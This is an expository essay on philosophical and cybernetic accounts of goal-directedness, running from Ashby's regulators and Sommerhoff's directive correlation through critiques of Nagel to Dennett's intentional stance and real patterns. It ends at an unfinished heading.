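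Choices that reduce the variety of outcomes can leave the room further from its target temperature. After a warming of 6 degrees, the bold choices leave the room 6 degrees too warm, although full cooling would have left it only 4 degrees too warm. Always choosing the coolest available setting that doesn't take the room below 0 keeps it closer to its original temperature, but produces seven different outcomes instead of three.

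The surroundings can reduce the variety of responses a regulator needs. If each outcome may appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum variety of outcomes falls by a further log *k*. A tortoise's shell has this kind of effect, since it turns many different blows and bites into the same negligible disturbance without the tortoise doing anything. Ashby contrasts the tortoise with an unarmored fencer, who has to meet each thrust with a suitable parry. Both keep their essential variables intact, but only the fencer needs a large variety of responses and has to watch the opponent.

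### Scoring the mice in bits

Ashby suggests judging a regulator by its results. Someone choosing between two thermostatically controlled water baths could subject both to similar disturbances for a day and compare the temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record carries less information about the disturbances. More generally, a good regulator blocks the flow of variety from the disturbances to the essential variables.

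Simply counting outcomes is too crude for the 80% mouse. It sometimes gets the cheese and sometimes doesn't, and so does the always-left mouse. But Ashby also proves the law for *entropy*, Claude Shannon's measure of average uncertainty, which takes account of how often each thing happens:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H_D(R) − H(R).

Here H(E), H(D) and H(R) are the uncertainties about the outcome, the disturbance and the response, and H_D(R) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once we know the disturbance. For the mice, the disturbance is the position of the cheese, which has 1 bit of uncertainty.

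| Mouse | H(R) | H_D(R) | H(E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese-seeking | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Always-left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese-avoiding | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 80% mouse's moves vary as much as the cheese-seeking mouse's, but some of that variety is noise, and all of the noise affects the outcome. Taken strictly, Sommerhoff's definition does not cover this mouse, because neither position of the cheese guarantees success. Ashby suggests that we can redraw the system's boundaries and count unpredictable interference as part of the disturbance. Suppose a breeze misleads the mouse one time in five. The disturbance then has four values (cheese left or right, with or without a breeze), and the mouse's moves match the cheese's position for the two values without a breeze.

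The cheese-avoiding mouse in the last row of the table never gets any cheese, so its outcome is as certain as the cheese-seeking mouse's, and certainty alone can't distinguish the two. Ashby recognized this problem in 1956, when he required a good thermostat to hold the temperature within close limits and also in the desired range. Conant and Ashby drop the second requirement. They define successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible, partly because entropy works even when we can only classify outcomes and not measure them. By this definition, an incubator that held a constant temperature would be completely successful even if that temperature killed the eggs.

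Their paper is best known for a theorem about models. It proves that, among regulators with the smallest possible outcome entropy, the simplest must act as a function of the events in the system it regulates. They call such a function a model, but it doesn't require a mind. The cheese-seeking mouse's model consists entirely of going left when the cheese is on the left and going right when it is on the right.

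### How close are Sommerhoff and Ashby?

Ashby thought he and Sommerhoff had much the same idea. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* he reprints Sommerhoff's diagram, calls his own "clearly related" to it, and matches up their terms, "if I am not misinterpreting him". Both use the term "response", and Sommerhoff's coenetic variable corresponds to Ashby's disturbance, the environmental circumstance to the table, and the focal condition to the outcome. Ashby adds that readers could use Sommerhoff's book to extend much of his own theory.

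Two of these pairs don't quite match. Sommerhoff's environmental circumstance is something like the pheasant's position, which changes as the bird flies, whereas Ashby's table is fixed and covers every combination of disturbance and response. Sommerhoff's focal condition is one particular result, while an outcome in Ashby's game may be good or bad.

Conant and Ashby's later version is a better translation. They separate the events in the rest of the system, S, from the full set of outcomes, Z, and define the good outcomes, G, as a subset of Z. The mapping φ takes each disturbance to an event in S, ρ takes it to a response, and ψ takes the response and the event together to an outcome. Regulation is good if ψ(ρ(*d*), φ(*d*)) is in G for every disturbance *d*. This condition is almost identical to the second of Sommerhoff's three requirements. But this version drops the requirement about mismatched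 pairs, so the net across the valley counts as a good regulator, and so does the always-left mouse if the goal is the left-hand square.

It is harder to say whether Ashby got the idea from Sommerhoff. His own papers on adaptation as equilibrium go back to 1940, ten years before Sommerhoff's book and three years before the essay by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. Ashby lists both works among the references for his chapter on adaptation, but he says he is making more precise the view of physiologists such as Walter Cannon, who had described how the body keeps its internal conditions constant. So Ashby knew Sommerhoff's book before he published the regulation game and may have borrowed from it, but calling the two schemes equivalent doesn't mean that one came from the other.

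Sommerhoff's later influence on Ashby is much clearer. In Ashby's own index to his private journals, the entries under *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)* run from 1958 to 1963. In them he restates the idea in set theory, works out how to get to it from simple equilibrium, and connects it with the correction of noise. In 1970 Conant and Ashby called Sommerhoff's approach perhaps the most general available and claimed that it had withstood twenty years of scrutiny.

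### Regulation without feedback

In Ashby's basic game, the regulator responds to the disturbance itself, before there is any outcome to correct. For example, a mouse that sees a cat coming can be in its hole before the cat strikes. The 1943 essay claimed that all purpose needs negative feedback, and its example of a snake striking at a frog fitted that claim awkwardly. For Sommerhoff and Ashby the snake is an ordinary case, because the frog's position guides the strike and the snake would have struck differently if the frog had been somewhere else.

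A regulator relies on feedback when it cannot detect a disturbance in time to block its effects. A thermostat cannot detect that someone is about to put a cold flask into the water bath, so it can act only once the water has started to cool. Ashby shows that this kind of regulation can never be perfect, because the regulator has to allow small errors in order to prevent large ones. If it kept the temperature exactly constant, the temperature would carry no information about the disturbances, and the regulator would have nothing to respond to.

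Conant and Ashby call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" and say that higher organisms increasingly respond to causes. Their example is a cow in a stream of icy air, whose blood gets warmer without cooling first because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. The cow also has a center in its brain that generates more heat when the blood cools, but this error-controlled center is kept as a reserve. This view nearly reverses the 1943 classification, in which feedback makes behavior teleological. Conant and Ashby may undervalue feedback a little. A thermostat responds to cold flasks, draughts, patches of sunlight and even disturbances its designer never thought of, whereas a regulator that responds to causes needs a way of detecting each one.

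Lee and McShea class Sommerhoff's account as behavioral and the 1943 account as mechanistic, even though Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow announced a behavioristic method in the latter. The classification makes sense because a feedback loop is a particular kind of mechanism, while directive correlation is a pattern that many mechanisms can produce. We can test for directive correlation by changing the coenetic variable and seeing whether the response changes appropriately, without examining the system's inner workings.

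We have to name the focal condition first. Ashby says that his book takes the goal as given. For example, a cat must keep dry, a fish must keep wet, and somebody has decided that one room should be hot and another cold. Once we have named a result, it is a matter of fact whether a system's responses are correlated with its circumstances with respect to that result. But several results may pass the same test. A hunter's shot deprives a pheasant's fleas of a host if and only if it kills the pheasant, so the hunter's aim is directively correlated with the bird's position with respect to both results.

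## Which cases defeat a purely behavioral or feedback account of purpose?

After Sommerhoff, several philosophers of science tried to define goal-directedness in a way that would cover torpedoes, kidneys and people without mentioning minds. Richard Braithwaite proposed one definition in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). Ernest Nagel proposed another in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and revised it in the 1970s. Both definitions rely mainly on what a system does. Critics have found that these definitions include some systems that have no goal and exclude some that do.

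Braithwaite took plasticity to be the mark of goal-directed behavior. Nagel also required persistence, and he described both in terms of a system's parts. His main example is the system that keeps the blood at about 90 per cent water. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If someone drinks a lot of water and the blood becomes too dilute, the kidneys and muscles change their rates and bring it back to normal.

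Nagel calls a system directed towards a state G if, when a change in one part would take the system out of G, other parts change to keep it there or bring it back. The wider the range of changes it can compensate for, the more strongly directed it is.

### The ball in the bowl

A ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any starting point within the bowl, so it has plasticity, and it rolls back when pushed up the side, so it has persistence. Yet hardly anyone thinks the ball has a goal. Nagel agreed that it doesn't, and admitted that without some further condition "well nigh all processes" would count as goal-directed, which would make the concept useless.

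The condition Nagel added, which he took from Sommerhoff, is that the variables governing the system must be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any values of the others at that moment. He illustrates this with the Watt governor, whose arms swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If we disconnect the governor, any engine speed can occur with any position of the arms. In the bowl, by contrast, the ball's distance from the bottom determines the force that pulls it back.

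This seems to exclude the ball, but Nagel doesn't make clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau tries several answers and finds a problem with each.

| What has to be independent | Problem |
|---|---|
| Any two variables that govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because gravity and the temperature, which changes the band's length, are independent |
| Two restoring forces | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes |
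| Two restoring forces that also work in coordination | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood |
| The disturbing force and the restoring force | Most genuine goal-directed systems fail, because they match one force to the other |
| The same two forces, apart from any balance that the system itself creates | The ball passes, because the balance depends on the bowl, and a shattered bowl would not return it |

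The last row gives Bedau's answer to Nagel's final version. Nagel wanted to distinguish between a balance that results from how someone has put a system together and one that results from the laws of nature alone. Bedau replies that the shape of a bowl is as much a part of the system's structure as the linkage between a governor and its engine.

I think Nagel has a better answer than Bedau allows. Somebody can hold a connected governor's arms still while the engine speeds up, but nobody can hold the restoring force on the ball constant while moving the ball up the side unless they also reshape the bowl. We could therefore require a goal-directed system to have a compensating part with a state of its own. This excludes the ball and the rubber and magnetic pendulums, since nothing in them changes its own state to make up for a push.

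But it doesn't exclude every system that, like the ball, has no goal. Take two water tanks joined by a narrow pipe, and let G be the state in which their levels are equal. At any moment, the left tank can be at any level, whatever the level in the right one. If we pour water into the left tank, the level in the right tank rises until the two match again. The tanks have persistence, plasticity and independent parts that compensate for each other, but they have no goal.

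Requiring a more complicated connection between disturbance and response does not help either. Bedau imagines hanging one pendulum from another, adding an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and making the length of a rubber band depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The resulting system is more complicated than a simple pendulum but no more goal-directed.

The biologist Ernst Mayr looked for the difference inside the system. He called a process "teleomatic" if it reaches its end simply by following natural laws, as the ball does, and "teleonomic" if an internal program guides it, typically a genetic program produced by natural selection. This excludes the ball and the tanks. Nagel objected that a knee reflex is also programmed but has no goal, and that we judge whether behavior is goal-directed without seeing a program. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions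 in Biology*, finds the second objection weak because it confuses how we recognize goal-directedness with what goal-directedness is. He worries instead that a genome is not much like a program, since what genes do depends heavily on their surroundings.

Bedau thinks a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl isn't acting purposefully because its motion lacks value. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, but nothing need benefit from the ball reaching the bottom. If an animal had a ball and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, the ball would roll exactly as before, but its rolling would now contribute to one of the animal's goals. This explains well why the same motion can be purposeful in one setting and not in another, but it means giving up on defining purpose by behavior, because the motion is the same in both. Bedau also concedes in a note that the benefit need not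 be real, since it can be enough that somebody believed in it or intended it, which brings minds back into the definition in at least some cases.

The simplest reply is to accept that the ball is slightly goal-directed, as Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted for the compass needle in 1950. Braithwaite and Nagel both allowed for degrees of goal-directedness. This reply is reasonable if we want a measure, which has to give the ball some score. But a deeper bowl returns the ball after harder pushes, so the ball should count as more goal-directed in a salad bowl than in a saucer, and it is hard to see in what sense it has more of a purpose there.

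### Looking for the Holy Grail

The ball shows that these definitions include too much. In 1959 Israel Scheffler argued that they also leave out clear cases of purpose. A knight who searches for the Holy Grail has a goal, but if there is no Grail, no signal from it can correct his course. This is a direct problem for Rosenblueth and colleagues, who held that attaining a goal requires signals from it. It is also a problem for Braithwaite, because nobody can reach a nonexistent object by several routes. Okasha mentions a similar case in animals, a salmon that swims home to a stream that has dried up.

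One reply is that the signals can come from something other than the goal. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is how goal-directed behavior in living things normally works. Blood platelets, for example, cannot detect an injury as such. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that an injury exposes. Similarly, an animal stops eating partly because its stomach is full, hours before the food has nourished its tissues. The paper calls the amino acids and the full stomach *markers*. The salmon could be following markers too, such as the smell of the water.

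Markers account well for the salmon but poorly for the knight. Hill and colleagues define a marker as either a feature of the thing it indicates or something systematically associated with that thing's existence. A nonexistent Grail has no features, and nothing is systematically associated with its existence. The definition also mentions the goal towards which the organism's behavior is directed, so markers cannot explain what it is to have a goal.

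A more general reply is to define goals by what a system *would* do. The knight, for example, would take the Grail if it were in the next chapel. Sommerhoff had already included unrealized circumstances in directive correlation, and Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, considers this approach the best chance of defining goal-directedness without mentioning goals or intentions. The approach also covers ordinary failures, such as a falcon that misses its prey.

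#### The cat at the mousehole

Scheffler raised a second problem, which he called the difficulty of multiple goals. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but no mouse comes out. The fact that the cat would have pounced on a mouse does not establish that it is after one, because it would also have gone for a bowl of cream if one had appeared, and it is not crouching there in the hope of cream.

We can answer part of this by asking what brought the cat to the hole as well as what it would do next. If the mice had moved to another hole, the cat would probably be crouching there. Moving the cream to another shelf of the refrigerator would have made no difference. This test uses only behavior and favors the mouse over the cream, but it can't separate goals that always go together. A cat that wants a mouse and a cat that wants something with the smell and movements of a mouse would crouch at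 the same holes.

Tugby describes another difficulty, which also arises in attempts to define dispositions such as fragility. Suppose the cat's owner is ready to offer it some salmon the moment a mouse appears. If a mouse did appear, the cat would ignore it and turn to the salmon. So it is false that the cat would catch a mouse if one came out, even though it is crouching there to catch one. We could add the condition that the cat keeps its current psychological properties, but then we would no longer be defining its goal by its behavior.

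The philosopher Andrew Woodfield considered adding a condition that no obstacles get in the way, but "obstacle" is hard to define. A complete list would be endless, since a dog, a closed door or a pulled muscle could each save the mouse. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the cat from catching the mouse, the definition reduces to the trivial claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it. By that standard, the cat's crouching is also directed towards cream, birds and anything else the cat might conceivably obtain.

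Testing what systems would do can still be useful. Engineers test whether glass is fragile without a perfect definition of fragility, and an experimenter can offer the cat mice and cream under stated conditions. But the experimenter has to choose those conditions, and will normally do so with some idea of the cat's goal.

### Goals that nobody can reach

Some goals are impossible to achieve, unlike finding the Grail, which could have existed. Lee and McShea report that the philosopher Douglas Ehring pointed out in 1984 that Nagel's account cannot handle impossible goals. Nagel requires that a system be able to adjust its parts until it finds a combination that produces the goal, so on his account a system cannot have a goal that no combination produces.

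Even a thermostat's behavior can suggest the wrong goal. Suppose someone sets the thermostat to 30 degrees, but the heater is too weak to get the room above 20. The heater runs all the time, and the room stays at 20. If someone opens a window, the room cools, then warms back to 20 after they close it. Judging by persistence, we would say the system's goal is 20 degrees. It would behave the same way if it were set to 35.

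The goal is out of reach only with this heater and in this weather, so we can still find it by asking what would happen in other circumstances. In a heat wave, the thermostat set to 30 would switch the heater off at 30 degrees, and the one set to 35 would do so at 35.

Impossible goals in mathematics are harder cases. Thomas Hobbes spent much of his later life trying to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a straightedge and compass. Ferdinand von Lindemann's work of 1882 implied that this cannot be done. Hobbes would not have succeeded under any circumstances, so we can't identify his goal by describing the circumstances in which he would have achieved it.

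When the mathematician John Wallis attacked Hobbes's constructions, Hobbes went on producing new ones. This makes more sense if he wanted a correct construction than if he wanted something possible, such as a construction that looked convincing, as a defender of Nagel might say. Dividing the project into smaller goals that he could reach, such as drawing a particular line, would describe each of his movements well enough but leave out why he made them.

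These examples show that having a goal cannot consist in being able to reach it, though persistence and plasticity can still be good evidence of a goal. The point also applies to bacteria and torpedoes, which presumably never try to square a circle, because the thermostat example is enough to establish it.

### Failing at one goal or succeeding at another?

Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads three degrees too high. We set the dial to 20, and the thermostat reliably keeps the room at 17. We could describe it as failing to keep the room at 20 or as succeeding at keeping it at 17. If we identify its goal by persistence and plasticity, the goal is 17. Bedau notes that, in general, a defective system would count as directed towards the wrong goal, because that is the goal it persistently reaches.

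Ehring gives the example of a bird of prey that regularly misses its mark and only wounds its victims. Its behavior fits the goal of wounding better than the goal of killing. Testing it in more situations may not help if it makes the same mistake in all of them.

The bird has no designer whose intentions could define its goal. The thermostat has an engineer who designed it and a person who set its dial, but Rosenblueth and Wiener had a good reason not to define a machine's goal by its designer's intentions. As Tugby recounts, they pointed out that a weapon could turn out to seek victims its designer never meant it to kill.

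The immune system is a particularly difficult case. In autoimmune disease, it attacks the body's own cells with the same mechanisms it uses against infections. Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy argued in 1984 that Nagel would have to accept the destruction of the body as the system's goal. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infectious agents. The immune system responds to certain molecules as markers of infection, and it goes wrong when the body's own cells carry molecules it cannot distinguish from those markers. Clotting goes wrong in a similar way when the collagen sequence on a fatty deposit in an artery triggers it without an injury.

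This is a convincing explanation of how a system with a goal can make mistakes. But someone could still insist that the immune system's goal is to destroy whatever carries those molecules, in which case autoimmune disease is a success. Hill and colleagues rule this out by judging biological actions against a standard of correctness. Platelets, for example, have to respond only when there is an injury, at the right time and with a clot of the right size. This standard comes from what the organism needs to survive. It cannot be found in the chemistry alone, since a large change to a marker may make no difference while a small one may be fatal.

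Biologists and philosophers disagree about where such standards come from. The best-known view is that natural selection provides them. On this view, the heart's job is to pump blood because earlier hearts were selected for pumping blood. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama derive them instead from the organism's present organization. The heart depends on a body that its pumping helps to maintain, so a heart that stops pumping fails by the standard of that body.

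They extend this idea to behavior, where habits can also depend on and sustain one another. An action has to begin in relation to a goal, adapt to disturbances, and end appropriately, whether by succeeding or by giving up. Their example of an error is an infant who has repeatedly found a toy in one place and keeps reaching there after watching someone hide it in another. They regard this as poor coordination between the infant's goals and its established ways of acting, so the infant can have the goal of getting the toy and still reach in the wrong place.

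Both views allow for error because they add either a history or a self-maintaining organization to the observed behavior. Neither helps much with the thermostat, which did not evolve and does nothing to keep itself in existence.

### Why turn to inner representation?

To handle all these cases, a definition would need something that specifies the goal even if the system never reaches it or reaching it is impossible. The specification would have to stay the same when the behavior goes wrong, so that we could compare the two and find the error. It would also have to help produce the behavior. Otherwise, sticking a label that read "bottom of the bowl" on the ball would give it a goal.

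An inner representation meets these requirements. Okasha describes a system that has an inner state representing the goal, compares it with the system's actual state, and acts to change the actual state. This is still negative feedback, but it needs no signal from the goal itself. The knight can represent the Grail even if there isn't one, and Hobbes could represent squaring the circle even though it is impossible. The thermostat's dial can represent a goal of 20 degrees while the room is at 17. The ball and the water tanks have no such representation. Fred Adams defended a version of this view in 1979, and Okasha thinks it is the most promising way to keep goal-directedness as an objective feature of the world.

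It has problems, however. Tugby doubts that simple systems such as thermostats literally represent anything. Okasha responds to this sort of worry by arguing that representation need not be conscious, and that cognitive scientists routinely attribute unconscious representations to organisms and their parts. But he admits that it is more controversial to say that a tadpole's genome represents the adult frog, as we might have to if the tadpole's development is to count as goal-directed.

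It can also be hard to tell from behavior whether a representation is there. *Portia* spiders take detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Experiments that Okasha cites indicate that the spiders follow a simple rule based on the horizontal lines they can see, although they seem to study the route beforehand.

Explaining goals by representations also risks circularity. If the cat's goal is a mouse because something in its brain represents a mouse, we need to know why that brain state represents a mouse and not cream. One popular answer, teleosemantics, is that a state's biological function determines what it represents. But Nagel explained functions as contributions to a system's goals, so combining his view with this answer would explain goals by representations, representations by functions, and functions by goals. We can avoid the circle by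 explaining functions by natural selection instead, but then a thermostat's dial represents 20 degrees only because people made it and read it that way.

Okasha accepts that the search for a shared inner mechanism may fail. If it does, he thinks we should conclude that a tadpole's development, a salmon's journey and a person's plans do not form a natural kind, and that we group them together because they all remind us of someone deliberately pursuing a goal.

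## What does Dennett's intentional stance say about having a goal?

An inner representation could explain how a knight seeks a Grail that doesn't exist, but it is hard to say what makes a brain state, or a thermostat's dial, represent one thing and not another. Daniel Dennett held that we have a reason to call some of a system's inner states representations only after we find that we can predict the system by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires.

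Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, defines an *intentional system* as one whose behavior we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He uses "intentional" in a technical sense rather than to mean "on purpose." Philosophers since Franz Brentano have used the word to describe how mental states such as beliefs and desires are about something, whether or not that thing exists.

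### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose someone is playing chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, she would work out the machine's physical state and use the laws of nature to trace the energy of her input through the circuits to the typed reply. This would work in principle, but it involves far too many variables. We mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when we predict that an unplugged computer will do nothing.

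From the *design stance*, she would ignore what the machine is made of and assume that it works as its makers intended. If she knew the program, she could follow its instructions and arrive at the same move. We predict alarm clocks this way without caring whether they run on springs or batteries. The method fails when a part breaks, and then we have to go back to using physics.

According to Dennett, the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complicated for even their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent did better to adopt the *intentional stance*, assuming that the computer wanted checkmate and knew the position of the pieces, and then asking what the most rational move would be. She might also assume it knew that she couldn't see four moves ahead. This stance takes the most for granted, because it assumes both that the machine is working and that its design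 is good.

The intentional stance also rarely picks out a single chess move, but its predictions can still be useful. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, estimates that in a typical position perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit. If there are 30 legal moves and the stance correctly narrows them to 6 equally likely ones, it reduces our surprise at the actual move by log₂(30/6), or about 2.3 bits.

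### Working out what a system wants

The strategy in *True Believers* has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett had already applied this reasoning to a mouse in 1971. The mouse can see a cat waiting at a hole on the left and some cheese at a hole on the right. It ought to believe that the cat and the cheese are where it sees them, and to want to eat and avoid danger, so we predict that it will go to the right. We can make this prediction without knowing anything about its brain or training.

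Dennett gives rules for working out which beliefs and desires a system ought to have. For beliefs, the rule is to ascribe all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. Ascribing a false belief requires a special explanation of how it arose, and that explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on a barstool is right that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. For desires, we start with basic ones such as survival, food and comfort, and add desires for whatever the system believes is a good means to them.

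These rules help us interpret the cheese-avoiding mouse. Mice ought to want food, so the rules favor a backwards nose over a dislike of cheese, provided there is some evidence that the nose is faulty. But this preference comes from what we know about mice in general, since the mouse's moves in the grid fit both interpretations equally well.

The same difficulty arises for people. Standing under a tree is evidence that a man believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and it is evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett admits that we can't break this circle in any particular case by looking at more behavior. He thinks we break it in general by assuming that most of a creature's beliefs and desires are the ones it ought to have. To interpret the inhabitants of a distant planet, we could start from what they need to survive and assume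 that natural selection has designed them well.

#### Why not predict movements or effects instead?

The psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to predict behavior without mentioning beliefs or desires. He put animals in boxes where they could earn food by pressing a bar. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press the bar with its nose. If training had connected a stimulus to a set of bodily movements, the mouse should jab its nose into empty air when the bar is moved an inch farther away, but we expect it to take a fifth step.

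A follower of Skinner could reply that the mouse has learned to make the bar go down by whatever movements it takes. This is close to Sommerhoff's and Ashby's way of describing behavior by its result. Dennett answers with the example of a man who is trained to press the button under the longer of two pictures and then shown the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make lines look longer or shorter than they are. The illusion fools him, which it wouldn't do if he had learned to pick whatever is actually longer. We can predict his mistake only from what he believes about the lines. An observer who scored only his results would record a failure, although his goal hasn't changed.

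### Is being predictable enough?

Dennett's central claim in *True Believers* is that a system has beliefs and desires if its behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, and that there is nothing more to having them. Having a particular belief means that the interpretation that best predicts the system includes that belief. Dennett spells this out for belief, but if the same test is applied to desire, a system has a goal if the most predictive interpretation includes that goal.

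The intentional stance handles some of the cases that troubled Braithwaite and Nagel. The knight can have the goal of finding the Grail without receiving a signal from it, because we can predict his next journey from his belief that the Grail exists and his desire to find it. Hobbes wanted to square the circle and believed he could, so it was no surprise that he answered each refutation with a new construction. We can expect this behavior without supposing that either man could have succeeded.

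But the claim seems to imply that far too many things have goals. Dennett raises this problem himself, using the lectern in the room where he is speaking. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

Dennett replies that the interpretation gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. We knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its belief and desire to fit. The same reply applies to the ball in the bowl, since anyone who knows about gravity can already predict where the ball will go. Ascribing beliefs and desires therefore has to improve on what we could have predicted without them, not just yield a correct prediction. Researchers working on formal measures have had to take this requirement seriously, because McGregor and colleagues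 prove that in their framework every system has some interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, even if a trivial one.

#### The Martians

If we require the intentional stance to improve predictions, we have to say whose predictions. An engineer can predict a simple thermostat from its mechanism and gains little by supposing that it wants the room warm. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. They could calculate the movements of every particle on Wall Street and so predict the closing prices days ahead. If they never needed to treat anyone as an agent, would we have no beliefs or goals from their point of view?

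Dennett thinks the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. The stockbroker could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see what these ways have in common, they have missed a pattern in the world.

In a second version, a Martian and a human overhear Mrs. Gardner on the telephone. She asks her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss, to buy a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same thing, but needs vast amounts of information about the car, the shop and the traffic, and he can't understand how the human managed with so little.

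This is a good argument that the pattern doesn't depend on our ignorance, but it doesn't quite show that the pattern is a set of beliefs and desires. Someone could agree that the human has found an excellent shortcut and still think that it works because of something in Mr. Gardner's head, and that having a goal consists in having that something.

#### What the thermostat lacks

Dennett is willing to credit a thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. But the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other devices, so the most it can believe is that some quantity is too high or too low.

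He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognize shivering people, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. The improved device also chooses its own fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to a different job without its noticing, so fewer interpretations fit it. Eventually, in practice, only one interpretation is left, and we can say that the device has beliefs about the temperature of this room.

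On this view there is no sharp line between a thermostat and a person, but internal complexity matters because a simple mechanism could not produce behavior as varied and appropriate as a person's. Dennett still puts prediction first, since he holds that an internal state counts as a representation only because of its role in controlling the behavior of an intentional system. If Okasha and Adams are right that a represented goal makes behavior goal-directed, then Dennett is wrong to explain representation in terms of intentional systems rather than the other way around.

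### When is a pattern real?

The reply to the Martians works only if there is a pattern for them to miss. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) illustrates what he means by a pattern with six pictures, each made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. The same program printed them all, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones in each row to make five black bars, and adding much more random noise to some pictures than to others. In one picture the bars are almost perfect, in others they are speckled but recognizable, and the last looks like pure noise.

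Sending one of these pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits. It is shorter to say that the picture consists of five bars and then list the exceptions. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, which says that data are random if no description of them is shorter than listing them in full. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it."

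Shannon's formula for entropy tells us roughly how long the list of exceptions must be. (The description of the bars adds a few more bits.)

| Share of dots that noise reverses | Bits for the exceptions | Saving out of 900 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

Even when a quarter of the dots are wrong, describing the picture as bars with errors takes 170 fewer bits than listing every dot. When the noise reverses half the dots, the description is no longer shorter. Dennett is reluctant to say that the bars are still there in that picture, even though the program began with them, because a pattern that nothing could recognize is close to a contradiction. By the same reasoning, a goal stored in a system but with no effect on its behavior would not really be a goal of that system.

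#### From patterns to measurement

The same calculation works for the mice. Suppose we watch the 80% mouse for 100 days and want to send a record of its moves to someone who already knows where the cheese was each day. A plain list takes 100 bits. If we say the mouse goes to the cheese and list the exceptions, we need about 72 bits plus a short statement of the rule. Assuming the mouse wants cheese saves about 28 bits. The same assumption saves nearly all 100 bits for the cheese-seeking mouse and none for the always-left mouse. Behavioral-fit measures base their scores on similar comparisons.

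Compression alone doesn't show that there is a goal, however. "Always goes left" perfectly describes the always-left mouse and is shorter than any description that mentions cheese. Even for the cheese-seeking mouse, "turns towards the smell" predicts its moves as well as "wants the cheese" does. To show that the mouse wants cheese, we would need to test it in situations where these two descriptions predict different moves, for example by hiding the smell and letting the mouse see the cheese.

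The person receiving the record also has to know where the cheese was. The philosopher Manolo Martínez and a colleague later based a criterion for real patterns on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data when given other data as input. This measure suits goals well, since a goal is supposed to connect what a system does with its situation.

#### The chess player made of dots

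One of Dennett's examples comes from the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. The game has a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbors on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly.

Some groups of cells hold together and move across the grid. People have shown that one could use them to build a general-purpose computer of about 10 trillion cells, which could play chess. To predict its next move from the rule, we would have to calculate the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realized it was playing chess could predict the move by looking for a good one. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine.

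Nothing in this world is hidden and its physics is trivial, yet an observer who takes the intentional stance still finds something that a cell-by-cell description leaves out. Skeptics can fairly point out that somebody would have had to put the chess program there.

#### Two observers, two patterns

If Jones sees the five bars and bets on the next dot, he'll make money as long as he allows for errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones dismissed as noise. Brown's description of the same data is more complicated, but it is wrong only 5% of the time. He says Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich because his easier method lets him make more bets.

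Dennett thinks both patterns are real. Description length can show which one gives the shorter account of the data, but it doesn't measure the work needed to calculate each prediction, which is what Jones cares about.

The disagreement matters more when Jones and Brown interpret a person. They ascribe slightly different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella, and over the years their predictions are about equally good. Then Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett says that even if Brown turns out to be right, Jones may be entitled to count his own mistake as noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. There may be no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs.

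Dennett concedes that a close look at the final moments would favor Brown, but he says that looking so closely means leaving the intentional stance. This protects his theory, but many people will find it hard to accept, because whether Ella intended to die seems like a fact about Ella.

### Is the stance only a useful fiction?

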